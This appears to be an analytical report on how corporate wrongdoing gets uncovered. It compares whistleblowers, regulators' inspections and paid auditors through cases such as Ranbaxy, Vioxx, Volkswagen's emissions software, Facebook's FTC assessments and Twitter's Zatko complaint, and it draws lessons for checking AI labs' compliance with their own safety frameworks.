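In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected an outside laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine and found identical results for separate patients. The inspection prompted Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, to ask an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the problem went. Thakur's team compared the company's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators around the world. In Brazil, for example, it found that the company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold there since 2000.

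Late that year Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had partly fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and informing regulators. The directors were mostly silent, and he resigned within two days. An internal investigation had detected the fraud almost as thoroughly as anyone could ask, but the company did not act on the findings.

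In December 2004, soon after that meeting, FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Ranbaxy's internal auditors spent ten weeks going through the books of Thakur's department. The company then accused him of visiting pornographic websites at work. He says its IT staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

In August 2005 Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official asked to speak with him. The FDA approved another Ranbaxy drug ten days after the call, but its investigators found Thakur credible and asked for urgent inspections. They advised the inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because Thakur had said the company forged records overnight.

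The inspectors returned to Paonta Sahib in February 2006. They found that the factory routinely threw away raw data and did not investigate patients' complaints. The chambers for testing how drugs age in different climates were full of stray samples, with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors also took samples of an acne drug, which degraded long before its expiry date.

The contrast between the two inspections is some of the best evidence that insiders can make inspectors more effective. The comparison is imperfect, because in 2005 Ranbaxy moved production of its US drugs to Paonta Sahib from another factory, so there may have been more to find the second time. But the later inspectors found what their colleagues had missed, despite giving the company almost three months' notice.

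Correcting the problems took much longer. In 2006 the FDA stopped considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib, but it left existing ones on sale. It also asked to see audits of the company by an outside consultant, Parexel. Ranbaxy claimed they were confidential, and in 2008 prosecutors went to court to get them. So independent auditors had examined Ranbaxy, but the regulator could not see their findings.

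Armed investigators searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters in February 2007, and Thakur filed a False Claims Act suit that year, after learning that the law existed. In September 2008, while a congressional committee was investigating the FDA's slowness, the agency blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs, including 11 it had approved after Thakur first contacted it.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that the company admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy paid $500 million, of which Thakur, the whistleblower, received more than $48 million. Prosecutors charged no executives. An earlier court settlement had also required independent audits of Ranbaxy, so the government turned to auditors when it needed continuing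 assurance about a company it no longer trusted.

### Vioxx

The hard part with Vioxx, a painkiller made by the US company Merck, was establishing that it was dangerous. Merck began selling it in 1999. The next year, a large trial found that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller, but that patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them.

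The dispute lasted until 2004. Merck was then testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, and this trial did include a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug that September.

Insiders and lawyers later revealed more about Vioxx. In November 2004 David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his findings on the drug. In 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised the naproxen study for leaving out three heart attacks, citing an internal memo that lawyers had obtained by suing Merck. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. The FDA had received the fuller data years earlier.

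Lawsuits over Vioxx also revealed that Merck had arranged for ghostwriters to write journal articles. But the whistleblower case that Merck settled for $650 million in 2008 was about rebates it had not paid and payments it had made to doctors for prescribing Vioxx and another drug. The False Claims Act had rewarded people for reporting how Merck sold Vioxx, while the drug's heart risk came out through clinical trials.

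An employee could have reported that Merck's scientists were worried about Vioxx, and an earlier warning might have saved lives. But employees could not have known how dangerous the drug was until someone ran the right trial, because heart attacks are common among older people and a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it.

### Unannounced inspections

Ranbaxy had three months' notice of its inspection, which was normal for a foreign factory, though US factories usually get none. While the company waited for the inspectors in early 2006, Thakur heard from former colleagues that senior managers had moved into the plants to produce missing paperwork. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. It reported that its inspectors found serious deficiencies there more than twice as often as in the US, despite the advance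 notice.

Two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, published figures in August 2026 for the agency's offices in India and China. The last column multiplies their totals by their percentages:

| Office | Fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 |
| India | 2026, to date | 76 | 87% | about 66 |
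| China | 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 |
| China | 2026, to date | 114 | 61% | about 70 |

With about two months left in the fiscal year, surprise visits in China had nearly doubled. In India their number had hardly changed, but their share rose because the office made far fewer announced visits. At the same pace, both offices would finish the year with roughly 30 percent fewer inspections than the year before. A factory in India now gets less warning of an inspection but may also be less likely to have one.

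It is too early to say whether the surprise visits find more problems. The FDA was still evaluating interim results from its pilot programme in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*, and Miller and Zeta do not report what the newer inspections uncovered. The findings also depend heavily on the inspector. According to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*, members of Congress found that some inspectors consistently reported problems while others reported none, and they questioned the inspectors' competence.

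There is some evidence that inspections still help. The FDA paused on-site visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which suggested that the pause may have harmed drug quality. If so, the visits had been deterring or correcting carelessness, which a count of scandals would not show.

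### What carries over to AI labs

The Ranbaxy and Cetero cases suggest that a tip is most useful when someone has the right to follow it up. Thakur knew far more than the FDA's inspectors, but he could not walk into the factory and take samples. If someone reports that an AI lab skipped its biology test, someone else must be able to demand the test records before anyone has time to fabricate them. The FDA can act against a drug company that delays an inspection or refuses entry, and RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the agency recently warned two ingredient makers for withholding records. If an AI lab withholds records from an evaluator it has invited in, the evaluator can only complain or leave.

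The secrecy problem also applies to AI labs. If outside experts examine a lab and only the lab sees their conclusions, the public is in the same position as the doctors who read about rivaroxaban, and a regulator may be in the same position as the FDA when it asked for Parexel's audits.

Drug regulators also have settled standards. The law requires companies to test their drugs before selling them, and a pill that breaks down before its expiry date has failed. Thakur could compare Ranbaxy's data with what the company had sworn to regulators and show that they differed. For AI models, experts have not agreed on how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before it fails, and labs largely choose their own tests. An employee who thinks a test was too easy can offer an opinion, which a manager or regulator will find much easier to dismiss than a forged record.

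Outsiders can detect some problems more easily in AI than in drugs. Researchers can question a released model as often as they like, whereas patients could not tell that Ranbaxy's pills were substandard. But some dangers, like that of Vioxx, will show up only in a careful comparison that somebody has to plan and pay for. If a lab never runs that comparison, its employees can report the omission, but they will not know what the result would have been.

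## Who uncovers wrongdoing at technology companies?

Volkswagen's most notorious fraud was a piece of software, and university researchers exposed it without any inside information. Facebook and Twitter were both under government orders to have independent experts check their privacy or security, yet the public learned about their problems mainly from insiders, journalists and the companies themselves. These cases are useful to compare because different people found the problem in each, but they are famous examples, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often each channel succeeds.

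### Volkswagen on the road

A carmaker needs approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board to sell a new diesel model throughout the US. In the main emissions test, technicians run the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds.

Much of the evidence comes from Volkswagen. The company's test centre in California tested its diesel models, and the company sent the EPA a signed statement about their emission controls, according to the *Information*, the document in which prosecutors set out their charges. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Its checks on cars already in use also took place on rollers.

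Volkswagen's engineers took advantage of this. One of them, James Liang, admitted that he and his colleagues began designing a new diesel engine for the US in about 2006 and realised that it could not meet the emissions limits. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*, they then wrote software that detected when a car was being tested on rollers. The EPA says the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

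The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that European researchers had found diesel cars emitting several times the legal limit on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how such cars performed in the US. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, just over a third of the budget they had first proposed.

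*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except on steep roads. In California's official laboratory, the first two cars each emitted about half the limit or less.

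The engineers did not name the makes and warned against generalising from three cars. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later identified the dirty cars as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and the cleaner one as a BMW X5. The BMW and the Passat used the same type of exhaust-cleaning system, so the technology could evidently work outside a laboratory.

None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated. After the study came out in May 2014, the regulators questioned the company and ran their own tests, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations. Prosecutors alleged that it blamed innocent technical faults and announced a recall that left the software in place, according to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016).

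In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California officials that the cars controlled emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road. Volkswagen accepted this account in the statement of facts attached to its guilty plea. The EPA formally accused the company the next month, 16 months after the study. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

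Some insiders had therefore known about the software for about nine years, and by the time one first told US regulators, outsiders already had most of the evidence. The outsiders succeeded because the cars were on sale and the emissions limit was a published number. Volkswagen controlled the data it sent to the EPA, but outsiders could drive its cars wherever they chose. Researchers who test released AI models have some of the same freedom. Still, the engineers could show only that the emissions were too high, and regulators, prosecutors and eventually employees had to establish why.

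### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had misled people about their privacy. The order required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, expected auditors to make sure Facebook was keeping the promises in its privacy policy.

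In 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected information about the people who took it and their friends. The quiz's developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected 87 million people. The *Guardian* reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, and Facebook learned of the sale around that time, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

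The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) then assessed the two years up to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Ortutay (2018), in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*, could not tell from the redacted assessment whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, though PwC could have read about it in a newspaper.

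The story became a scandal only in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, spoke to the *Observer* and the *New York Times*. Wylie had worked for the company that received the data, not for Facebook. An AI lab's contractors and business customers may likewise know things that the lab's own staff don't know or won't reveal.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) offers the best explanation of how PwC could have missed the problem. Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, found that Facebook and Google had chosen a type of assessment called an attestation. The company's management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable and selects the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the assertion is true. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump over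 a bar the athlete designed.

Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC tested these controls rather than only reading the privacy policy, but testing the controls a company lists cannot show that the list is complete. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook generally did not vet outside developers before letting them obtain large amounts of user data, and that it enforced its rules less consistently against developers it was making money from. To discover this, an assessor would have had to trace where the data went. Gray found no sign of such tracing in the assessments, although the redactions may have hidden it.

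Even the FTC was unsure what PwC had examined. It wrote to Facebook in 2015 and 2017 to ask how far the assessments covered companies Facebook had bought. In reply to the first letter, PwC said it had left out acquired companies that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's privacy controls.

The assessments did contain at least one useful warning. PwC's first report, in 2013, included a caveat about Facebook's arrangements with makers of phones and other devices, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Some of these manufacturers could get information about users' friends, including friends who thought they had blocked this sharing. PwC still reached a favourable conclusion about Facebook, and the public learned about the arrangements years later from the press.

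### A stricter assessor

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's new allegations and accepted a new order, which took effect in 2020. The order required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently and not rely mainly on what management said. It also barred Facebook from misleading the assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these rules, covering the six months from October 2020. Facebook (2021) said the report ran to more than 230 pages and was based on extensive access to its staff and documents. Protiviti credited Facebook with building the foundations of an effective programme but also identified "gaps and weaknesses". In May 2023 the FTC argued that these weaknesses were broad and significant enough to put the public at substantial risk.

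PwC's and Protiviti's assessments of Facebook offer a rare chance to compare a shallow assessment with a deeper one at the same company. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook had rebuilt its privacy programme between the two, and a new programme is likely to have gaps. The FTC's order also explicitly told the assessor to look for gaps. But PwC's favourable conclusions are poor evidence that independent assessors can't find problems, since Protiviti found many once the FTC changed the instructions.

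The public learned much less from the stricter assessment than the FTC did. In the published copy of Facebook's letter about the assessment, redactions cover most details of Protiviti's findings.

The findings also did not lead to quick correction. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta (formerly Facebook) from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given the assessor a role much like that of an auditor who must approve each release. Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the dispute was continuing in April 2026. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer has argued that only a federal court has authority over the settlement.

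### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook while Protiviti was examining the company's privacy programme. She left in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper began publishing articles about them that September.

Some of the documents described research on Instagram, which Facebook owned. In one presentation, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on most issues in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

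Many scientists outside the company had also surveyed teenagers, but they could not find out what Facebook's researchers had told its managers. Haugen's documents therefore did more to show what the company knew than to settle whether Instagram was harmful. Protiviti probably would not have revealed any of this, however good its access, because its job was to assess privacy.

Other documents concerned "cross-check", a system that shielded celebrities and politicians from the usual enforcement of Facebook's rules and covered about 5.8 million users in 2020. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, had asked about cross-check. Facebook answered that it used the system for only a small number of decisions, and the board had no way to check this. After the *Journal*'s articles, the board concluded that Facebook had not been fully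 forthcoming.

Within two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In October 2023, dozens of US states sued Meta, alleging that it had knowingly designed its products in ways that harmed young people.

The disclosures may also have made the company more careful about what it studied. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on the dangers its virtual reality products posed to children. According to the *Washington Post*, documents that current and former employees gave to Congress suggested that lawyers had begun screening sensitive research after Haugen's leak. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since 2022, including some on the safety of young people.

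If the researchers are right, a company that expects leaks may investigate less, leaving little for its employees or auditors to find. The finance and drug studies did not measure this effect of whistleblowing. Haugen could reveal Facebook's findings only because Facebook had done the research and written it down. An authority that can require such research would help, as drug regulators do when they require clinical trials.

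### Peiter Zatko

Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011. The California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026) says intruders had been able to read private tweets and post false ones from any account, including Barack Obama's. Twitter paid no fine, but it agreed to maintain a security programme and have an independent assessor check it every other year.

The assessments did not prevent another long-running violation. Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter let advertisers target users through the phone numbers and email addresses those users had provided to secure their accounts. Twitter blamed a coding error. The practice became public because Twitter disclosed it, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling* (2026). In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order.

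Two months later Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker whom Twitter had fired as head of security that January, sent a complaint to the SEC, the Department of Justice and the FTC. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. He said that far too many employees had access to the systems that ran the live service, and that the company did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts. He also accused executives of misleading people about the number of fake accounts. Twitter said that his complaint was full of inaccuracies and that it had fired him for poor performance.

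The authorities took Zatko seriously. The FTC opened a new inquiry after he complained, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In 2023, Platformer's *The FTC takes aim at X* reports, the Department of Justice told a court that Twitter, by then renamed X, had failed to delete all the data of departing users, and raised concerns about employees' access to data. The filing overlaps with two of Zatko's main claims. But the department was arguing against X's attempt to escape the order, so the filing supports his claims but doesn't prove them.

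The FTC's later concerns about Twitter under Elon Musk are not further confirmation of Zatko's allegations, because they were about Musk's instructions rather than the problems Zatko had reported. Musk bought the company in October 2022, nine months after Zatko had left. MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* reports that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, later defended the agency's investigation of Twitter. She wrote that the FTC's staff had been "right to be concerned", because Musk had told employees to do things that would have violated the order.

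Musk cited the claim about fake accounts when he tried to back out of buying Twitter, but he completed the purchase before the case went to trial, so the claim was never properly tested. No court has publicly ruled on whether Twitter violated the 2011 order in the ways Zatko described. In May 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or let it expire at the end of the year. According to the FTC, the company argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left. If X succeeds, the independent assessments that the order requires will end.

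### Where the evidence was

Outsiders did best when they could test the product. They would have had much more trouble finding the problems at Twitter, because a user cannot tell how many employees can read a private message, whereas Zatko could because security was his job.

But insiders who know about a problem may not report it. Volkswagen's engineers had carried out the fraud themselves and risked prosecution if they reported it. Haugen and Zatko had no part in creating the problems they reported, and both had been at their companies for about two years or less. Most of the drug industry whistleblowers were also new to their company or job. So if an AI lab's safety staff have all worked together for years, fewer of them may be likely to report a problem.

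Narrow assessments paid for by the company did badly. This may be partly because assessors are reluctant to upset a client, but that can't explain what happened at Volkswagen, where the testing laboratory belonged to the government of California. The laboratory measured real emissions against a strict numerical limit, and the cars still passed. Its weakness was that Volkswagen knew in advance exactly what the test would be. Independence did not solve that problem, but an unannounced drive on a public road might have.

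The skipped biology test at an AI lab would resemble the Twitter case more than Volkswagen's, because the evidence would be in the lab's records and employees' memories. An assessor who worked as PwC did might confirm that the lab had a policy of testing every model and someone in charge of it. An assessor under Facebook's 2020 order would have to pick some releases and ask for their test results. If the release without the biology test was among them, the lab would have to admit that it had no results or fabricate them.

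## How much can counts of past cases prove?

In the count by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 26 large corporate frauds and auditors exposed 16. Such a count leaves out wrongdoing that never came to light, as well as wrongdoing that people decided against because they feared discovery. It is therefore not enough reason to prefer whistleblower protection to audits for AI labs.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI labs would break their own safety frameworks 100 times a year without audits, and that audits deter 50 of these violations. Of the other 50, auditors catch 5, insiders reveal 10, and 35 stay hidden. Anyone who counted only the exposed cases would conclude that insiders are twice as useful as auditors, because the count leaves out the 50 violations that audits deterred.

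If the labs stopped the audits, all 100 violations would happen. If insiders still revealed one in five, they would expose 20, and 80 would stay hidden. If the labs had instead kept the audits and silenced the insiders, only 45 would have stayed hidden. The audits did much more good than the insiders, yet ending the audits would make the insiders' record look even better, because insiders would have exposed 20 cases and audits none.

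The example assumes that audits deter violations and whistleblowers don't. If fear of whistleblowers had prevented those 50 violations and the audits had deterred nobody, the count would still be 10 to 5, but ending the audits would do little harm. Nobody can tell from a count of exposed cases which of these two situations is the real one.

It can also be unclear who deserves credit for discovering a fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) re-examined their earlier cases for frauds that auditors had helped to expose. They included some that the company or a financial analyst had revealed after the auditor issued a qualified opinion, a formal reservation about the accounts. They had originally credited these cases to the company or the analyst. Both classifications are reasonable, but an analyst who started from the auditor's reservation might never have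 found the fraud without the audit.

### Seeing, reporting and acting

It is more useful to ask what chance each channel has of getting a particular violation corrected. Someone must be able to see the violation, must then report it, and must reach a person who does something about it. If we knew the chance of success at each step, given success at the steps before, we could multiply them together. The numbers here are again invented:

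| Channel | Can see the violation | Reports it | Someone acts | Violation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 80% | 15% | 50% | 6% |
| Audits | 30% | 60% | 90% | 16.2% |

In this example, insiders see most violations but rarely report them, and half of their reports lead to no action. Auditors see far fewer violations, but they usually report the ones they see, and the board or a regulator usually responds.

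Oversight can fail when people don't notice a problem, don't report it, or don't act on a report. PwC did not see how freely outside developers could take Facebook users' data, Volkswagen's engineers kept quiet about their software for years, and Ranbaxy's directors did nothing when their head of research reported the fraud.

If the two channels fail independently, they do better together than either does alone. Insiders fail 94 percent of the time and audits 83.8 percent, so both fail 78.8 percent of the time (0.94 × 0.838), and at least one succeeds the other 21.2 percent.

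In practice, auditors and insiders may both fail on the same violations. Suppose that only one violation in three leaves written evidence. Auditors can see only those, and employees report only those because they don't want to accuse an executive without proof. To keep each channel's overall record the same, assume that auditors see 90 percent of the documented violations and insiders report 45 percent of the ones they see. In a documented case, insiders then have an 18 percent chance of success and auditors a 48.6 percent chance, for a combined chance of 57.9 percent. But the two-thirds of violations that are undocumented have no chance of correction, so the combined chance over all violations falls to 19.3 percent.

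The total could fall as low as 16.2 percent if auditors would have caught everything that insiders reveal. The drop is small because insiders contributed little. Shared blind spots reduce the total more when both channels are strong. Two channels that could each correct half of all violations would together correct 75 percent if they failed independently, but only 50 percent if they caught the same violations.

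Whether insiders or auditors rank higher depends on numbers that nobody has measured at an AI lab. If insiders reported 45 percent of everything they saw instead of 15 percent, their chance would rise to 18 percent, ahead of the auditors. If auditors had so little access that they could see only 10 percent of violations, their chance would fall to 5.4 percent, behind the insiders. Protecting whistleblowers would help by increasing the share of violations that insiders report, and giving auditors more access would help by increasing the share that auditors can see.

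### The frauds nobody found

Dyck and colleagues used the Enron scandal to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after Enron did. About a fifth of large listed US companies had been Andersen clients and needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed, as did journalists and short sellers searching for another Enron.

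The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, looking for frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. To illustrate the method, suppose fraud emerged at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny had exposed all of it at the Andersen clients, then the true rate at the other companies was also 6 percent, and only a third of their fraud had come to light.

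The real ratio depended on what the economists counted as fraud:

| Measure | Estimated share detected in normal times | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to expose | 29% | 21 |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 168 |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 47% | 63 |
| SEC accounting enforcement actions | 52% | 59 |

Their best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It combines the top two rows because a new auditor was most likely to find those problems. They also estimate that about 10 percent of large listed US companies were committing fraud in an average year. As in their earlier work, these are alleged frauds.

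The method would overestimate hidden fraud if clients of Andersen, the auditor that missed Enron's fraud, had been more dishonest than other companies. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. A separate comparison within Texas, where Enron was based, also found no difference. When the economists repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, former Andersen clients were no longer significantly more likely to have a fraud exposed.

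The other assumption, that all fraud at the former Andersen clients was detected, is almost certainly false. In perhaps a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner in charge of the audit moved to the new firm and took the client along. If some fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true share detected is lower than the estimate. It is also lower if the Enron scandal led to closer checks on all companies.

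Every version of the paper implies that a great deal of fraud stayed hidden, but the exact figure is less certain. The auditor measure rests on only 21 cases, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake rather than fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft of the same paper, estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud.

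If a third of frauds come to light, the 216 cases in the original count were part of a total of about 650. Employees, who exposed 26 cases, would have caught about 4 percent of all fraud, and auditors, who exposed 16, about 2.5 percent. Employees still exposed more than auditors, but both groups exposed only a small share of the total.

At these rates, employees' silence is weak evidence that a company is honest. If 10 percent of large companies are committing fraud, learning that no employee has spoken up about one of them lowers the chance that it is committing fraud only to about 9.6 percent. Silence from its auditors would lower the chance even less. These companies were audited every year, so the old kind of audit did not provide much assurance against fraud, though it may have deterred some.

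But the events after Enron also suggest that auditors could have found much more. Among former Andersen clients, auditors helped expose frauds at about 3.4 times the usual rate. The new auditors had a fresh view of the accounts and a strong reason not to miss anything, but no extra legal powers. Somebody at each company had presumably known about the fraud all along, and it took outside pressure to expose it.

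### Auditors and villagers

Researchers can avoid relying on exposed cases by running an experiment and measuring the wrongdoing themselves. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports such an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. It is probably the closest existing test of whether public scrutiny can replace audits. Each village was about to build a road of sand, rocks and gravel with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Officials could steal from the project by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done for free.

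Olken chose some villages at random and told them, before construction began, that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their road project. The auditors would check the books, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at the usual 4 percent or so.

Olken also tested two kinds of public monitoring. Project officials had to explain their spending at village meetings, but people thought it rude to attend without a written invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. In some randomly chosen villages, the research team had 300 or 500 invitations handed out before each meeting. In others, each invitation also came with an anonymous comment form, and a researcher read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

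To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug into the finished roads and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any. The difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road had really cost was the missing money:

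| What the village received | Missing without it | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third. The effect was similar in most versions of the analysis, but in one the drop was only 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Both kinds of public monitoring had small effects on total missing spending, which could have been due to chance in every version.

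The engineers measured the roads before most of the audits took place. In each district, one village had received a preliminary audit during construction, but those villages did no better than the ones still waiting for the auditors. So the reduction came from the expectation of an audit.

The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but most of it was poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or unrecorded bids. They had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any. The audits still reduced theft by about $468 per village and cost about $335, but they would have looked almost worthless if Olken had judged them by how many thieves they exposed.

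Public monitoring changed what happened at the meetings. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, and villagers returned around 140 completed comment forms per meeting. They also discussed corruption more often. But only about 3 percent of meetings led to serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier. The comment forms made such action more likely, but it was still too rare to save much money.

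The invitations reduced the theft of wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up a much larger part of the budget. Villagers seem to have known more about missing materials than about missing wages, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. A worker who challenged the wage bill might get paid. But if a villager complained about missing gravel, everyone would share the benefit of a slightly better road, while the villager alone would have to argue with the village head. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person would like somebody else to complain.

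The results also depended on who handed out the comment forms. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points where schools sent the forms home with children, though the drop was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It did not fall where neighbourhood heads distributed the forms. Replies in those villages were more favourable to the project, which suggests that the heads had given the forms to its supporters. An anonymous reporting system at a company can fail in the same way if the managers under suspicion control who uses it.

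The village audits also made relatives of the person running the project 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. This may have been a way to keep some of the money in the family, since the auditors didn't check who got the jobs. Olken considers this explanation likely but unproven. If he is right, people under audit may move their misconduct to whatever the auditors ignore.

The audits also relied on public opinion. They had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent. Criminal prosecution was unlikely, but village heads had to listen to the auditors' findings in front of voters, who could punish theft without having to find it themselves.

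### When the client pays the auditor

The auditors in Indonesia were paid by the government rather than the villages they audited, but most auditors depend on the organisations they audit for their income. Half of the auditors who exposed frauds in the US count lost the client, which might lead others to keep quiet. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether a different arrangement would make auditors more honest in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

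The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have independent environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

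Before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements. The regulator barely read the reports. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them. The people involved had known about the problem for years, but that had not been enough to fix it.

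The trial included 473 factories, mostly in textiles. The researchers assigned about half at random to a new system. Under that system, they chose the auditor for each factory by lottery and paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then visited the factories without warning and repeated about 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned more.

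Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories under the old system as well. For soot and dust, the auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

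Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where honesty no longer lost them business. This makes it unlikely that the new system had merely attracted better auditors. It also counts against the idea, which Duflo and colleagues take from earlier psychological research, that auditors cannot be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

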